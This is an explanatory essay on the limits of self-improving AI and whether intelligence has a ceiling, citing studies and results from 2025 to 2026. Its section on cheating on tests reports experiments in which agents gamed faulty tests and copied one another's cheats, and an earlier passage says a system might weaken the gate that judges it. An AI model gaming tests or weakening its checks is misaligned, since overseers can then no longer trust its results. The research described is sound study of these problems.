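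Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that a system is guaranteed to learn from enough examples, whatever the data look like, if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of the whole family of models it could turn itself into. The capacity of a family of models is the largest number of examples it can fit whatever their labels are. Without that limit, a series of changes that each seem sensible can remove the guarantee.

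To keep the guarantee, they propose accepting a change only if it clearly improves results on separate data and stays below a capacity limit set in advance. This also limits how many changes a system can make. If every accepted change has to lower the error rate by at least τ, their number is at most

(initial error − lowest possible error) / τ

If the system's error starts at 30% and can fall no lower than 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the system can make at most 20 changes.

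These guarantees cover the worst case, so learning can still succeed without them. Wang and colleagues accept that today's neural networks often do well despite having far more capacity than this theory would allow. But they argue that a network of fixed size is a safer choice than a system that can keep enlarging itself based on limited evidence.

The guarantee also requires that the system cannot change the gate, because a system rewarded for passing may benefit from weakening it. A second gate could protect the first, but it would need protection too. Wu and colleagues likewise put the evaluator, test data and record of past tests out of the system's reach. An open-ended self-improving system changes its own tests by definition, so it loses this protection unless someone outside the system judges the new tests.

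Systems that keep their test fixed have the best guarantees, but they are also the least able to correct a badly chosen goal. Chen and colleagues describe loops that are honest and stable but pursue a goal that is no longer worth pursuing, and nothing inside the loop can reveal this. Such a system might keep raising its score on last year's problems without ever detecting that they have stopped mattering.

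### Cheating on tests

An agent can also pass a test without doing what the test is supposed to measure, for example by writing a program that recognizes the test and prints the expected answer. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how it spreads among them. Each programming problem included a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could fail the test or report the fault.

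When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, they could see a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. After seeing an accepted cheat in the record, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of the effect came from the instructions, which told teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents got the same message, 30 of 68 cheated, even though they had no cheat to copy. Without the message, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated.

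Rejecting cheats did not stop agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw the cheats in the record, where nearly all were marked as rejected, went on to cheat. Agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat. Warnings worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but that number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings.

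Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so cheating was not inevitable. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on one problem, but every agent followed the rules on the next. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the results do not show how often such outbreaks occur in ordinary work.

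They are still a warning for self-improving systems, whose ability to copy is supposed to be one of their main advantages over people. The channel that spreads a useful method to thousands of agents within minutes can spread a cheat just as quickly. Vaid did not change the models' weights, but a system that trained its successor on accepted work could make the cheat permanent.

### How people find out whether they have improved

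People copy rule-breaking as well. Vaid cites research in which people broke rules more often after seeing signs that others had done so. People also aren't good at judging their own progress. METR found that people overestimated AI's effect on their working time. Human knowledge has improved anyway, because individuals aren't the final judges of whether they are right.

People cannot rewrite their brains, which protects them from some bad changes. A student who adopts a bad theory still has the brain that learned it and can learn a better one, but a program that edits itself can destroy the ability it needs to undo the damage. The Darwin Gödel Machine has to discard new versions that can no longer edit code, and it can do this only because the agent does not control the archive or the rules for using it. Engineers can, however, restore an earlier version of a program or run the old and new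 versions on the same task, whereas people cannot compare themselves with who they would have been after a different education.

People also have peers, who have had different teachers and may gain a reputation by finding a mistake. Copies of a model are less useful as critics because they tend to fail together. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents based on two Claude models on 55 software problems. A majority of the agents failed on 23 of the problems, so a vote among them would have been wrong 42% of the time. Models from different companies might make more varied mistakes, but the experiment tested only Claude models. Models also still judge research plans poorly. In a test reported by Chen and colleagues, twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about whether 1,099 research proposals were sound.

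Real-world results are the other outside check on people. A bridge stands or collapses whatever its designer believes. Machines can use this kind of evidence too, and in much of AI research they get it quickly, because a program runs or fails within seconds. But it may take years to learn whether a system has become better at choosing research projects. Getting faster feedback requires a substitute, such as a judge's prediction of which projects will succeed, and the system can then improve only as far as that judge is reliable.

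## Whether intelligence has a ceiling, and how far above people it lies

A system that could reliably tell good changes from bad ones would keep improving until there were no good changes left to find. If it stopped only a little above the cleverest people, recursive self-improvement would produce something like a very large, fast research institute, but if it stopped far above them, the result would be much harder to imagine. Chalmers and other careful defenders of an intelligence explosion accept that there is a ceiling, but a machine could run into several, and some may be much lower than others.

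### Six kinds of ceiling

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes six of them.

| Ceiling | Example | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner loses a game whose rules favor the opponent | The same limit |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has only one star to supply energy | A brain that runs on about 20 watts |
| Type of hardware | Chips of the present type could become only about 200 times as efficient as in 2023 | Neurons, which people cannot exchange for anything faster |
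| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network might still waste most of its computation | The brain's built-in way of learning, though people can add methods such as algebra |
| Training data | No text contains the skills that nobody has written down | One lifetime of experience, though people can go and look for what they are missing |
| Early stall | The first system is too poor a researcher to find its own next improvement | None for people today; chimpanzees come closer |

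Only the first is a limit on intelligence itself, and it applies to both people and machines. The others depend on what a mind starts with and the resources it has. People face some version of most of them too, but when a machine reaches the limit of one kind of chip or algorithm, engineers can look for another kind, though they may not find one.

More resources raise the second ceiling, but in the very long run their supply grows slowly. The galaxy has about 200 billion stars, and machines could spread to them no faster than light, so the space within the machines' reach would grow at most with the cube of time. Between years 10 and 20 of such an expansion, that space would grow eightfold, while anything that doubles every year would grow about a thousandfold. A mind that filled the galaxy would also be slow, because a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross it.

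Early stalls have already happened on a small scale. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, discusses two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat: AM, which looked for interesting mathematical concepts, and Eurisko, which could also revise its own rules of thumb. Both seemed to work well at first but then stalled, because each new concept gave them more combinations to search through. After decades of such failures, many researchers dismissed unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall offers evolution as a counterexample, because it faced the same growing search and still progressed beyond single cells.

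Self-improving systems could therefore stop at very different levels, and an intelligence explosion need not end in a perfectly rational machine. A system that ran out of training data might be brilliant at mathematics but poor at anything people learn mainly by doing.

### Problems that more thinking does not solve

In a game with 20 stones, two players take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The second player can always win by making each pair of moves add up to four, so a superintelligence that had to go first would lose to a child who knew this rule. In checkers, a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so a player who never makes a mistake cannot lose to any opponent, however intelligent.

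Other problems have answers that take too long to compute. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through *n* cities. A classic exact method takes about *n*² × 2ⁿ steps, so each extra city roughly doubles the work. For 100 cities, this is about 10³⁴ steps, which would take the New Carlisle data center over half a million years. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more cities in the same time.

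Cleverness helps more than this calculation implies. Programs that exploit the structure of real maps have found the shortest route through tens of thousands of cities, and a slightly longer route is usually good enough. But for some problems, no method is fast in every case. Computer scientists have proved that if chess is extended to boards of any size, every method of working out who will win takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, at least for the hardest positions.

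In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors in measurement grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose that the error doubles every two days. If a forecast starts with an error of ε and becomes useless at an error of *E*, it lasts for

2 × log₂(*E*/ε) days

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times as accurately extends the forecast by 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Measuring it a million times as accurately adds about 40 days. Adding a whole year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as accurate, which no physical instrument could achieve. A superintelligence might make better use of the available measurements than people do, but it would face the same limit.

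Thinking also cannot fully replace evidence that nobody has collected. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that Archimedes could not have discovered relativity because he lacked calculus, algebraic notation and the results of later experiments. Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence could infer much from very little evidence. Luuk replies that a prediction becomes knowledge only after a test, and that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. This example also supports Bostrom, because the physicists had the right answer 48 years before the particle was detected.

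A mind can sometimes deal with events it cannot predict. Nobody can forecast the storms of the winter after next, but people can build houses that withstand them.

### How much intelligence speeds up discovery

In the same November 2026 paper, Luuk uses a simulation to estimate how much faster a superintelligence would make discoveries. An agent tests hypotheses one at a time, and only some of them are productive. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses is productive, the chance that a test succeeds is

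β + (1 − β) × *r*

An ordinary agent has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If half of the hypotheses are productive, the ordinary agent's tests succeed 55% of the time and the superintelligent agent's 95%, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If productive hypotheses are extremely rare, the success rates approach 10% and 90%, and the superintelligent agent is nearly nine times as fast, which is the limit however hard the problem is.

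The gains in the simulation ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. They were smallest when most of the knowledge already existed and no hypotheses were useless, and largest when most hypotheses led nowhere and each test was slow. In that slow setting, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in a similar setting where tests were 100 times as fast. In this model, intelligence saves time by avoiding dead ends, but it doesn't shorten the necessary tests.

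The cap of nine depends on using 0.1 for the ordinary agent. For an agent that chooses almost at random, the cap is 1,000, and the largest gain in the simulation was 82. Nobody has measured β for human scientists, so the model cannot show how much faster a machine could be than they are.

The model also assumes that a test takes the same time whoever designs it. If a superintelligence found a way to run each test in a tenth of the time, the cap would be 90. Luuk answers that a new method must first go through slow tests itself, but accepts that later tests could then be much faster and that the simulation leaves this out.

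Each simulated test also gives a yes-or-no answer about one hypothesis, while a real experiment can settle many questions at once, for example by sequencing a whole genome instead of one gene. Luuk argues that the cap already covers this, because a perfect chooser wastes no tests. The cap does cover the tests saved by avoiding dead ends, but an experiment that confirms ten good hypotheses at once also saves nine tests that even a perfect chooser would have needed.

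Another assumption is that intelligence is a single number that stays fixed throughout a run, so the agents never get better at choosing. They all choose from the same list of hypotheses and end up with about the same knowledge, some sooner than others. The model therefore excludes by assumption any idea that a more intelligent agent could have but a less intelligent one could never try.

### Whether there are ideas that people cannot grasp

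Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, defends a similar view of human thought. Deutsch, a physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, reasons as follows:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory.
3. The brain is a universal computer.
4. So people can think anything that a machine can, except where they lack speed or memory, and technology can supply both.

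The weak point in the argument is the step from carrying out a computation to understanding it. With enough paper and time, a person could work through a chess program's calculations by hand and play the move it recommends without knowing why the move was good. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that a limit on memory also limits which theories a mind can hold, so a difference in the amount of memory becomes a qualitative difference between minds. Deutsch would answer that people can add memory to their brains. Perhaps they can, but the claim would then be about people with machine parts rather than people as they are.

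The astronomer Martin Rees holds the opposite view, that just as apes cannot understand quantum mechanics, there may be something beyond it that people cannot understand. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* defends Rees on the grounds that natural selection designed people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. This proves less than it seems to, because some people understand quantum mechanics even though natural selection did not design them for that either.

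In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel raises the differences between people as an objection to Deutsch's view. He says that more than a fifth of American adults cannot do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and he finds it hard to believe that all of them could work out the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch attributes such differences to what people have learned and want to learn, except in cases such as brain damage. Patel replies that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone can understand everything, but it does not show that there are ideas nobody can understand.

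Hall avoids the problem by looking at groups. The inductive bias that lets a mind learn quickly also makes some ideas hard for it to reach. But people in a scientific community have different biases, and somebody's may fit a given problem, as Alfred Wegener's did when he proposed that the continents move. Hall thinks an average person may fall just short of being able to learn without limit, but sees no upper bound on what science as a whole can learn. Machines would then differ from people "quantitatively and not qualitatively". This argument rests on science's good record so far, which would look the same if science had a limit it had not yet reached.

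A difference in speed alone could still be enormous. Hall calculates that a machine with human intelligence and 1,000 times human speed could take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. People could not keep up with it even if they could in principle understand everything it wrote.

### Why the answer depends on the measure

How far a machine is above people also depends on the measure used. If a system gets a fraction *p* of its tasks right, it makes one mistake in every 1/(1 − *p*) tasks on average. The last column of the table shows how likely it is to finish a 1,000-step job without a mistake, if mistakes are independent.

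| Accuracy | Tasks per mistake | Chance of 1,000 correct steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | practically zero |
| 99% | 100 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 90% |
| 100% | infinite | 100% |

Suppose that people get each step of a task right 99% of the time and a machine 99.99% of the time. Measured by accuracy, they are almost equal, and the machine has little room to improve. But the machine will usually complete a long job at which a person who cannot correct mistakes along the way will almost certainly fail. If the machine stopped making mistakes altogether, its accuracy would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, but the time between its mistakes would become infinite.

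An infinite time between mistakes does not require infinite intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this infinity to one in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole. That infinity appeared at the black hole's edge, and physicists needed decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates.

Whether intelligence has a ceiling depends on some choices of measure but not others. If one measure is the logarithm of another, either both have a ceiling or neither does. But a system that got every task right would have reached the ceiling on accuracy and could still learn to do the tasks with less data, which would make it more intelligent by Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency.

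### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

The strongest evidence that human performance is not a ceiling comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard math problems. When its hardest level, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best systems had gone from failing nearly every problem to failing about one in 42. But the people who set the problems know the answers, so even a perfect score could not show how far a system can surpass them.

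The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence, because nobody knew how to prove it. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed what amounts to a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a simple estimate. Mathematicians tried to prove it for 167 years. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm that all the steps are valid.

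Alpöge and Claude together proved the Riemann hypothesis, which no person had managed alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore shows that it is possible to go beyond the limit for people working without AI, but not how far above that limit Claude is, because one success after many failures could come from a large advantage or a small one.

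The proof also bears on the dispute between Deutsch and Rees. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version in ordinary prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages and was unreadable. At ten pages a day, a mathematician would need 68 years to read it. For now, people know that the hypothesis is true without understanding why. Deutsch could call this a shortage of time and memory, and someone may yet find a short proof that people can follow. Until then, the practical effect is much the same as if the proof were beyond human understanding.

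Mathematics is also an unusually favorable field, because a computer can check every attempt and no step has to wait for a laboratory. People had also chosen the Riemann hypothesis as the question to work on, and models were still far behind researchers at choosing questions on the IdeaTaste benchmark. Luuk accepts that mathematicians can gain knowledge by reasoning alone, but points out that a theorem gives no control over the physical world until someone uses it to build something.

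There may be as much room above human performance in medicine, politics or running a company, but these results are little evidence of it. A doctor's skill depends partly on what researchers have measured in patients, and a politician's success depends on what other people decide to do. A machine might do far better than the best people at such work, or the best people may already be close to what the available information allows.
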